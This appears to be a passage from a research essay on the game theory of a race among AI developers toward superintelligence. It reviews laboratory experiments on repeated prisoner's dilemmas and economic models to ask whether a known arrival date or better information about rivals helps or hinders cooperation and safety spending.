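Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), tested whether a known end makes people cooperate less. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a new partner for each game. In half of the sessions, the roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued. In the other half, the players knew in advance how many rounds there would be. Dal Bó matched the average lengths of the two kinds of game. For example, a game with a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so it was compared with a game of exactly four.

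In the first round, 46% of players cooperated when the end was random and 35% when they knew which round would be the last. By the fourth round, those rates had fallen to 35% and 11%. Dal Bó found a rate of about 11% in single-round games, so players seem to have treated a known last round as a game with no future. The gap in the first round suggests that some players had already reasoned backward from the end.

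The students also responded to the threshold for *q*. Dal Bó used two payoff tables. By the calculation above, cooperation needs at least a 54% chance of another round with the first table and 45% with the second. When the chance was 50%, both players cooperated 3% of the time with the first table and 19% with the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but 19% is still low, so a high enough chance of another round makes cooperation possible but not likely.

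The end is always close in a four-round game, but *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) reports on a longer one. Forty pairs of students at Royal Holloway, University of London, played at least 22 rounds, each with the same partner throughout. Ten pairs knew that the game would end after round 22, and they cooperated 41.8% of the time. Another ten knew only that it would last at least 22 rounds, and they cooperated 51.1% of the time. For the other 20 pairs, the game had a fixed chance of continuing after round 22. They cooperated 60.0% of the time when that chance was one in six and 61.3% when it was five in six.

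None of these differences was statistically significant. Each version had ten pairs, and some pairs cooperated almost always while others hardly cooperated at all, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The clearest result was that pairs who knew which round was the last cooperated less in the final three rounds. The two random endings produced nearly identical results, which is hard to reconcile with the theory, since cooperation should have been possible only when the chance of continuing was five in six.

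These students played the game once. People who play it many times might learn to defect earlier. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) looked for this in data from five earlier experiments and a new one. In the new experiment, students played up to 30 games with changing partners. Each game lasted four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder.

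Students learned two things that had opposite effects on cooperation, which explains why earlier researchers had disagreed. At first, many switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. They gradually learned to cooperate up to some round and defect after it, which raised cooperation early in the game. But they also learned to defect a little before their partners did. In the eight-round game with the easier payoffs, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90%, while the most common round for a first defection became about one round earlier with every ten games played. In the four-round game with the harder payoffs, first-round cooperation soon fell to about 20%.

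Embrey and colleagues then fitted a model of learning to each student's choices and simulated a thousand games. First-round cooperation was still above 80% in the most favourable version, but it quickly fell below 10% in the other three.

Their explanation for the difference is a measure of how much trust cooperation requires. In the example with ten known rounds, a developer that always races gets 14 points against a rival that paces until the other races, and 10 against one that always races. A developer that paces until the other races gets 30 and 9. If *p* is the chance that the rival will reciprocate, cooperating is the better of these two plans when

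30*p* + 9(1 − *p*) > 14*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/17

One chance in seventeen is very little trust, but with four rounds left the chance has to be more than one in five. With two rounds left, even certainty isn't enough, because the two plans earn the same. (Against a rival that reciprocates, racing only in the last round earns more than either plan, which is how the unravelling starts.) In the new experiment, an eight-round game with the harder payoffs and a four-round game with the easier ones both required a *p* of about 40%, and first-round cooperation was much the same in both. How many steps the players had to reason back through seems to have mattered less than what they stood to gain from trusting each other.

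Developers will face the arrival of superintelligence only once, without thirty practice games first. That favours cooperation if they behave like the students. But their advisers could work out in an afternoon what the students needed many games to learn.

### How little doubt it takes

Cooperation unravels fully only if both sides know the final date and each is sure that the other is purely self-interested, sure that the other is sure of this, and so on. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied a game with a small chance that one player follows tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying whatever the other did last. A self-interested player then has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player, because its first unprovoked defection reveals that it isn't one, and both sides defect from then on. Far from the end,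 that reputation is worth more than the gain from one round of cheating. The number of rounds in which either side defects therefore has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt, not on the length of the game.

Under Kreps and colleagues' formula, both sides cooperate whenever more than 63 rounds remain, unless they settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both. This assumes the payoffs above and a one in ten chance that the rival plays tit-for-tat. If a round is a month, that is more than five years, so the formula covers none of the time left to developers who expect superintelligence in two years. If a round is a week, it covers the first 41 weeks of those two years. Kreps and colleagues note that cooperation can last much closer to the end than the formula implies.

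Even if B knows that A is self-interested, A may keep cooperating because it isn't sure that B knows, and B does better by acting as if it doesn't. In another version of the model, each player sees a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of a cooperator. For AI, this would mean that each developer only has to think its rival might be afraid of superintelligence. But both sides must have this doubt, and even then they may defect from the start.

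In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. Embrey and colleagues found less support for it. When they removed the most cooperative students from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only slightly faster, so a few dependable cooperators can't have been the main reason the rest cooperated.

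Doubt about who knows the date can also make cooperation possible. Neyman, in *Cooperation in repeated games* (1999), proved that players can cooperate even when both always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin and almost always know it exactly, provided that the number isn't common knowledge. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a discussion paper on the same problem, uses a margin of a single round. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, tested a similar situation with real players, telling one player in each pair the true number of rounds and the other a number five lower. Both players knew that the game would end, and knew that the other knew, but the end was not common knowledge, and many players cooperated.

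Salmi's model shows why this works. Two partners each know when they will leave, but not when the other will, and the game ends when the first one leaves. A partner with two periods left would like to stop working now. But the other partner probably has longer left and doesn't know the end is near, so the first can get one more period of work out of the other by working now. If the two deadlines are independent, cooperation survives under exactly the same condition as if neither partner knew when they would leave.

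Cooperation becomes harder when the partners' deadlines are likely to coincide. If each partner's work benefits the other three times as much as it burdens the one doing it, the simple rule of working until the other shirks can hold only while the chance of a shared deadline is below one half. At higher chances short of certainty, the partners can still cooperate for nearly all of a long game if each starts to shirk at random as its own deadline approaches. Each further day that a partner works is then evidence that its deadline is later.

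Salmi also covers a case closer to superintelligence, in which the game ends for everybody on the same date, and each player probably knows the date but can't be sure the other does. Cooperation can survive in this case too. Salmi concludes that an organisation may do less damage by telling its workers privately that their collaboration is about to end than by announcing it.

A public warning about the danger of superintelligence can help cooperation, because developers who already fear it learn that their rivals do too. But publishing a date could remove the uncertainty that was leading them to keep their promises. A forecaster who publishes both, as the AI Futures Project did in November, may therefore both help and harm cooperation.

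Relying on the date staying private would be unwise. Salmi expects the result to fail if the players' deadlines become more closely aligned over time, or if players can learn each other's deadlines by waiting. Developers' forecasts would probably converge as evidence built up, and some would leak.

### How fast a rival can answer

In the games so far, a player who defects benefits for a whole round before anyone can respond. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) almost eliminated that delay. Their 240 subjects, mostly students at the University of Bologna, could switch between cooperating and defecting every 0.16 seconds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point a second, and mutual defection earned nothing. A player who defected on a cooperator gained 2 points a second, while the cooperator lost 2.

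In 60-second games, players cooperated 65.5% of the time when they knew the end and 66.9% when it was random, which is not a meaningful difference. In games of about 20 seconds, they cooperated 63.3% of the time with a known end and 52.3% with a random one. Bigoni and colleagues think this is because some of the random games ended so quickly that defecting earned players more, so they took longer to learn that cooperation was usually better.

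In the 60-second games with a known end, a player who met a defector took 1.75 seconds on average to stop cooperating. Someone who defected from the start could gain about 3.5 points before the other player responded, compared with 60 from cooperating throughout. Players still stopped cooperating near the end, but later as they gained experience. Cooperation ended on average 17.7 seconds before the end of the game in the first six games, and 7.1 seconds before in the last five. By contrast, Embrey's students, who moved in rounds, learned to defect earlier.

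Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2011) explain the theory in the working paper that preceded the article. If players can respond instantly, every moment before the end is followed by another in which a player who is betrayed can retaliate, so backward induction has no last round to start from. Response speed seems to be what matters. In an earlier experiment by Friedman and Oprea, players who could move only eight times in a game cooperated less than half as much as those who could move almost continuously.

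For AI developers, then, a round is the time it takes to notice a breach and answer it. Suppose that two developers know superintelligence will arrive in 24 months. With the payoffs above, the trust that each needs depends heavily on that delay:

| Time to notice and answer a breach | Rounds left | Chance that the rival will reciprocate must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24 | 2% |
| 2 months | 12 | 5% |
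| 6 months | 4 | 20% |
| 12 months | 2 | Even certainty is not enough |

Responding faster also helps when nobody knows the date. If developers need a year to respond, the threat of retaliation works only while the chance of superintelligence arriving in the next year is at most 50%. If they need a month, the threat can work even when that chance is 90%, because the chance that superintelligence doesn't arrive in any given month is still 83%, and cooperation requires only 50%.

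AI developers would respond to cheating much more slowly than the students in Bologna did. They would have to detect a hidden training run, confirm that it broke the agreement, and then restart work they had stopped. Their response might also do little harm to the cheat. In the laboratory, a defector's income fell as soon as the victim responded, but a developer that has secretly gained six months keeps its lead when the others start racing again. The others would need a response that takes the lead away, such as cutting off the cheat's supply of chips. If AI speeds up research as the date approaches, a two-month delay in responding that would have done little harm early on might give the cheat enough time to reach superintelligence.

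There are also more than two developers. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) found that cooperation falls as the number of players grows, even when the players can respond almost continuously and the payoffs for cooperating or defecting alone stay the same.

Promises would be worthless from the start only if developers agreed on a firm date, or at least a firm latest date, and expected that no one could retaliate against the winner. They would also have to believe that racing would benefit them even in the last round, and be sure that no rival would match their restraint. Developers are far from agreeing on a date, and they can hardly be that sure of one another. Even without such certainty, slow detection could do much of the same damage, because it leaves few rounds in which to retaliate. If developers could detect and respond to a breach within a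 month, a known date two years away would leave most of that time for promises to work. Promises would still be hardest to sustain in the last few months, when breaking one could do the most harm.

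## Does better information make developers go faster or cut safety?

Developers with no agreement between them each decide how much to spend and how careful to be. A developer can reach superintelligence sooner by spending more on chips or by testing less, which makes its system less safe. Knowing the date, or how close rivals are, could affect spending and testing differently.

### Why uncertainty slows spending

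Suppose a project costs 100 and will turn out to be worth either 200 or 20, with equal odds. The builder can start now, or wait a year and find out which. The project is worth 110 on average, so starting now yields an average profit of 10. A builder that waits will go ahead only if the value is 200, so it has an even chance of making 100, an average profit of 50. At a discount rate of 10%, 50 in a year's time is worth about 45 today. Waiting is therefore better, even though starting now would be profitable on average. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

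If the builder knows from the outset that the value is 200, starting now is worth 100 and waiting is worth 91, because delay costs money and there is nothing left to find out. If the builder knows that the value is 20, it never starts.

A data centre built to train superintelligence is a gamble of this kind, because its chips will be out of date within a few years. It might be worth 200 if superintelligence arrives in 2028 and 20 if it arrives in 2045. The developer would have no reason to wait if the announced date were 2028, and would not build the data centre if the date were 2045. So whether a known date speeds up spending depends on the date.

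Better information may have sped up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast accurately how long the work would take, and it drastically increased its spending. The forecast can't have been the only reason, since the country had entered the war in December 1941 and feared a German bomb.

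### A rival that won't wait

If a rival might take the prize while the builder waits, waiting is worth 45 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the chance of losing the prize. If the rival is certain to take it, waiting is worth nothing, and the builder should start now for its expected 10. But waiting is still worth more than 10 unless *r* is above about 78%.

Starting early is also less attractive if the rival does the same. If both build at a cost of 100, and each has an even chance of winning a prize with an expected value of 110, each expects to lose 45. If both know that the prize is worth 200, each expects to break even. Uncertainty can therefore hold back even rivals that fear each other, and good news about the prize removes some of that restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites a 2002 model by Weeds in which enough uncertainty leads both rivals to delay.

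Tan thinks the race to AGI is different because waiting offers no protection. A company that stays out of a failing market keeps its money, but a developer that stays out of the race still suffers if its rival loses control of an AGI. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, π the chance that the system is safe, and *D* what a disaster costs each developer. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

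- for the developer that deploys first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other developer: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a developer compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, no matter how large *D* is. But a developer that goes first expects to gain overall only if *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where each developer deploys first even though it expects to lose by doing so.

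For example, suppose the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 50%, and the loss from a disaster is 100. Developers then deploy for any prize above 20, although deploying is only worth it above 120. With a prize of 100, a developer expects −10 from going first and −50 from going second. If the loss from a disaster is 1,000 instead, developers still deploy for any prize above 20, but deploying is only worth it above 1,020. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which developers deploy at a loss, without deterring deployment.

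This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would give both developers 0. If A is sure that B will wait, A does better by waiting too, which makes this another coordination game. With the numbers above, A should wait if it thinks the chance that B will deploy is below 20%. If the disaster's payoff is −1,000, going first yields −460 and going second yields −500, so the threshold rises to 92%. A worse disaster therefore does deter a developer that has real doubt about whether its rival will deploy. Tan's result holds only if each side is almost certain that the other won't stop.

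Tan acknowledges this assumption, saying the model covers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models an earlier choice by two states, each deciding whether to race or pause, to find the costs at which pausing is in a state's own interest. Which model fits depends on what developers believe about one another. A known date would not settle that, although a date a few months away could convince each developer that the others did not intend to stop.

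Tan also considers developers that trust their own precautions more than their rival's. Suppose A thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and B's only 40%. With a disaster cost of 100, deploying before B is worth an extra 10 to A. That covers the whole cost of deploying, so A would rather go first for any prize, however small. The worse A thinks a disaster would be, the larger this bonus. Better information about the danger could therefore speed up the developers that take it most seriously, unless it also convinced them that they were no safer than anyone else.

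One remedy in Tan's model is to share the prize. In the example, guaranteeing the second developer about 45% of it would prevent the early deployment, and the necessary share approaches half as the disaster grows. Another remedy is to require a deposit that developers forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. To work fully, the deposit would have to be twice what the disaster would cost each developer, which Tan admits nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still help.

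Tan expects reliable monitoring to have opposite effects early and late in the race. While it shows that a rival is years away, the leader has time to be careful. When it shows that the leader is about to finish, the laggard may deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan argues this informally rather than deriving it from the equations, and it applies only if the laggard has a system to deploy. But a public date could well have the same effect, with developers taking care while the date is distant and rushing once it is near.

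*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the market is above a critical size, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each developer more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on whether the market is above or below that size. In this model, a known date that attracted investors would therefore almost certainly shorten the race, but it could make disaster either more or less likely.

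### When the laggard gives up

Information can also end a race, as economists found when they studied patent races in the 1980s (notably Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole 1983; Harris and Vickers 1985). If progress is predictable, firm A is one month ahead of firm B, and each can see how far the other has got, then A can match any pace B sets and still finish first. B would lose everything it spent, so it gives up, and A can slow down to whatever pace suits it. The race is fiercest when the two are level, because neither has a reason to give up.

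A developer that is behind stays in the race if it has some way to overtake the leader. It might have a lucky breakthrough, or it might work in secret and pass the leader before the leader notices. So it has more reason to continue when progress is unpredictable or hidden, and better information can take that reason away.

Suppose everyone knew that developer A would build superintelligence in March 2029 and developer B in June, and that neither could go any faster. B would have no reason to keep spending to come first. It might still want its own system, if coming second is worth something, or it might put the money into stealing A's. A would be under less pressure to cut corners, though it would have only three months to spare. If both were due in March, equally good information would give each a reason to save every day it could.

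The risk also depends on how much the laggard minds losing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that a larger gap lowers the risk when the two sides are not very hostile and raises it when they are. The patent-race logic is therefore more reassuring for two companies in one country than for two governments that each regard defeat as intolerable.

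### Ignorance as a safeguard

In the models so far, developers either have had time for safety work or haven't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to give up, and examines how that choice depends on what they know about each other's abilities.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

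Suppose first that there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because success is worth 1 if it wins and 1 − *e* if the rival does, and in either case the AI has to work. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

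*s* × *e*/μ = 1/2, which means *s* = μ/(2*e*)

Teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams therefore take more precautions than weak ones, and disaster is likely only when both teams are weak, because otherwise a strong and careful team wins. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. If it chose a higher level, the weaker team would have reason to lower its own safety and overtake. In this case the danger comes when the teams are close in capability, however strong they are.

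These formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. As the range of capability widens, private knowledge becomes much safer than public knowledge, because two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability. When enmity is low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, as in the fourth row. With five teams, ignorance hardly helps, because each team has only a one-in-five chance of winning and so has less to lose by gambling on safety.

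None of these teams knows or forecasts a date. But Armstrong and colleagues compare the first condition to AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build, which a forecast would have told them. A developer that learns how long its own approach will take learns its own capability, and if it also learns its rivals' dates, it learns their capabilities too. In the second row, the first step raises the risk from zero to 33%, and the second raises it to 42%. Developers now know far more about their own abilities than they did in 2013, so they have probably taken most of the first step already.

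The model also leaves out many ways information could be useful. Its teams can't use what they learn to negotiate, stop, or spend more money instead of taking more risk, so they can only go faster by cutting safety.

### How much a small lead is worth

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the model but add luck. If two states have scores *k*<sub>A</sub> and *k*<sub>B</sub>, then

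chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp[−*m*(*k*<sub>A</sub> − *k*<sub>B</sub>)])

Here *m* measures how decisive a lead is. Suppose two states are level and both take full precautions. If one then drops half of its precautions, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% when *m* is 1, and to 95% when *m* is 6.

In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, *m* = 6 is also the point above which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. Below it, public knowledge is safer.

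When states know each other's capabilities, those that are far apart relax, while those that are close cut their precautions to get ahead. The temptation to cut is strong when the slightest lead wins, because two states that know they are level can each gain almost everything by being a little less careful. As luck comes to matter more, the same cut improves their chances less, so both quickly restore their precautions. When each state knows only its own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states that gamble without knowing how strong their rivals are. A slightly larger role for luck hardly changes their calculation, so they become careful more slowly. Once a lead is indecisive enough, the benefit of public knowledge to states that are far apart outweighs the harm to those that are close.

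This makes public knowledge look somewhat better than it did in the earlier model. But a race is already quite decisive if a developer can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 95% by dropping half its precautions, and a race to superintelligence might be more so. Even then, the harm from public knowledge can be slight. *Racing to the Precipice* describes the extreme case with no luck, and its formulas give a risk of 49% for the plotted example under both private and public knowledge. The harm is much larger when capabilities vary widely, as in the third row of the table.

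Decisiveness is probably linked to how predictable the date is. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat confidence about a technology's timeline as a sign that states believe *m* is high, because both come from knowing which efforts will produce results. If so, the conditions that make a date knowable also make it dangerous for close rivals to know where they stand. But the link isn't strict, because an industry-wide trend can be steady enough to predict the year even when which company gets there first still depends on luck.

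The historical examples fit the model loosely. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed the United States that it was slightly behind. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the American programme as urgent, gave it priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. In the same month the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The true number was secret, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviets had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

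Better information in the late 1950s might have prevented some of that build-up, although it continued for years after the Americans knew the truth. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. In both cases, the United States raced because it overestimated its rival's progress. Accurate information would presumably also make a developer less inclined to race if it had overestimated its rivals, but not if it had underestimated them.

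Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a race in which either the winner's or the loser's tests can cause a disaster. This makes everyone less careful, because each state's precautions slow it down just as much but determine only part of the overall safety. If the winner and loser contribute equally to safety and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about anyone's capability choose only 55% of the safety they would choose if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless they would have had safety to spare. Developers of superintelligence may be in this kind of race, since a trailing developer's training run could also go wrong.

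### Short races and long ones

A race can also become more dangerous simply because it is short. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams need a set number of rounds to reach AI supremacy. Each round brings a small benefit, and the team that finishes first takes a large prize. A team that ignores safety works *s* times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but risks a setback that wipes out its earnings.

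If the prize for winning is 10,000 and the benefit is 4 a round, the prize averages 100 a round in a race of 100 rounds, so almost nothing matters except finishing first. In a race of a million rounds, the prize averages only 0.01 a round, and teams gain mostly from the small benefits. The prize and the benefits are equally important at 2,500 rounds.

For short races, the results follow from a simple comparison of earnings per round. Two safe teams split the prize. Two unsafe teams also split it but finish *s* times as fast, and each keeps its share only if it avoids the setback, which strikes with probability *p*. Safety is therefore better for both when

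1 > *s*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

But teams in this model copy whichever approach earns more, and an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. In a population that is half safe and half unsafe, safe teams earn more only when

1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

In this model, if cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast, unsafe development takes over when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, even though everyone would be better off if all teams were safe. Below 33%, speed is better for everyone, and above 78%, the risk alone is enough to keep teams careful. If cutting corners doubles a team's speed, the range is 50% to 83%.

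In a long race, safe teams generally win out if unsafe teams are likely enough to suffer a setback or be caught cutting corners. When corner-cutting is rarely caught, safe teams do especially well if they respond to unsafe rivals by cutting corners too. This agrees with the theory of repeated games, in which retaliation works because players expect to keep interacting for a long time. Han and colleagues add that in some long races the teams are more careful than is good for them, so encouraging risk would raise everyone's earnings.

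The length of the race matters here, not how precisely anyone knows it, but a forecast could change how long developers expect the race to last. A company that expects superintelligence in 2050 can make money from ordinary products and protect its reputation for reliability. If it becomes convinced that the date is 2028, the prize for winning the race outweighs both. News that the date is later than expected should have the opposite effect.

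Han and colleagues report that their limits stay the same when the teams share the setback, which makes the model more relevant to AI. In the model, teams also learn over many races by copying others who succeed. This is harder to apply to AI, because nobody will have seen an earlier race to superintelligence.

### People in a laboratory race

The models differ on what a developer does when it learns that it is behind. It may give up, as in the patent-race models, or take more risks, as Tan expects. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in that position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them, and asked each to play a company in a technology race. The main analysis covers 338 people.

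In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the other player did. After every round, each player saw the other's choice, earnings and position. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied split it. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. A player who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half of it.

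Nobody knew when the race would end. It lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%. They had also predicted that players' appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant effect. The 10% version, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect.

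The finding in the paper's title comes from an unplanned analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step that a player was ahead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe next. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis adjusted for what the player had done in the first round, and not significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.113). In a simpler version that doesn't treat different kinds of previous round separately, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weak.

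Players responded more clearly to their rival's previous choice. In the analysis that separates the kinds of round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high after the rival had chosen it, which would raise a player's chance of choosing it from 50% to about 65%. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout. The type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for this, and there the odds rose by only about a third, just short of significance (*p* = 0.057).

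The participants could not have followed the patent-race theory, because a player who was behind had no way to drop out and save money. The Unsafe option also paid more in every round regardless of position, and only the winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was going to lose still had reason to keep choosing Unsafe. By contrast, an AI developer that was behind would be spending billions and could cause a disaster without winning.

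A known last round would probably have made the race less safe, because a lead of half a step was enough to win. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who choose Safe throughout tie and earn 59 each. If one of them switches to Unsafe only in the ninth round, that player wins the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback and can expect about 99, while the other gets about 9. If both switch, each can expect 54. These payoffs make the last round a prisoner's dilemma. A player who knew which round was the last could wait until then to choose Unsafe, when the other would have no chance to respond.

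## If everyone understood the payoffs, would developers hold back?

The hopeful view assumes that developers race because they misjudge the stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that judging them correctly would not help. In a passage quoted in the 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, he calls a safety treaty fanciful because two governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. Economists have models that can test the two views. In these models, everyone knows the profits, the danger and how fast safety work is advancing, so any racing must have a cause other than misjudgment.

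### Racing against a moving safety level

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change speed at any moment. The safety level, the most capability that anyone can handle safely, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below that level. Once it goes above, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. Pacing together means that both firms develop at speed *g*, staying exactly at the safety level.

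A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when both advance. The effective hazard, λ, sums up the danger. It is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing forever exactly as unattractive as the true, changing risk makes it. The outcome depends on how λ compares with two cutoffs:

- (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together
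- (1 − *g*)α, the profit growth that a leading firm gives up if it slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing

If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, no equilibrium has both firms pacing forever. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing in all circumstances no longer is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. A firm that races for one unit of time multiplies its profits by about 7.4, before counting the damage its rival does. Assuming a constant hazard, the table shows what each unit of profit becomes after one unit of time, multiplied by the chance that no disaster has happened by then.

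| Effective hazard | Chance of disaster if they race | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26% | 2.01 | 1.65 | 1.00 | Racing |
| 0.7 | 50% | 1.35 | 1.65 | 1.00 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 70% | 0.82 | 1.65 | 1.00 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

In the first row, Aschenbrenner is right. Both firms know that racing carries a 26% chance of ruin, and they race because the profits are worth the risk. In weighing that risk, they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. In the last row, the hopeful view is right, because a leader does better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't.

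In the middle row, the troubling one, both firms would rather pace together, both know this, and each knows that the other knows. Racing is still an equilibrium because a leader that slows down alone gets 1.00 instead of 1.35. Each firm needs a reason to expect the other to slow down, and explaining the payoffs again wouldn't provide one because both already understand them fully.

The middle range is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it would disappear if a rival's progress did no harm. The more business the firms take from each other, the more often the outcome remains open even when they fully understand the payoffs.

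Faster safety research makes it easier for developers to hold back. If it raises *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.3 allows pacing and a hazard of 0.7 is enough to rule out universal racing. This calculation assumes that the risk jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes the safe point. If the risk instead grows steadily from zero, universal racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close *g* comes to 1.

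Everyone also has to understand the payoffs early. If capability is already above the safe level, firms must pause until safety catches up, giving up growth and remaining exposed to disaster while they wait. With a hazard of 0.7 and the discount rate of 3 that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, two evenly matched firms will wait only if the pause is shorter than about 0.07 units of time. With a hazard of 1.2, they will wait up to about 0.19. If a government learned the truth well after developers had passed the safe level, the developers might be unwilling to stop even if they were fully informed.

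### Why a leader can't fix this alone

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a failed attempt. One firm is exactly at the safety level, the other is slightly behind, and the hazard of 0.9 is in the middle range. The leader slows to the safe speed and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race too, having gained a short period of safety but lost its lead. This plan is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start.

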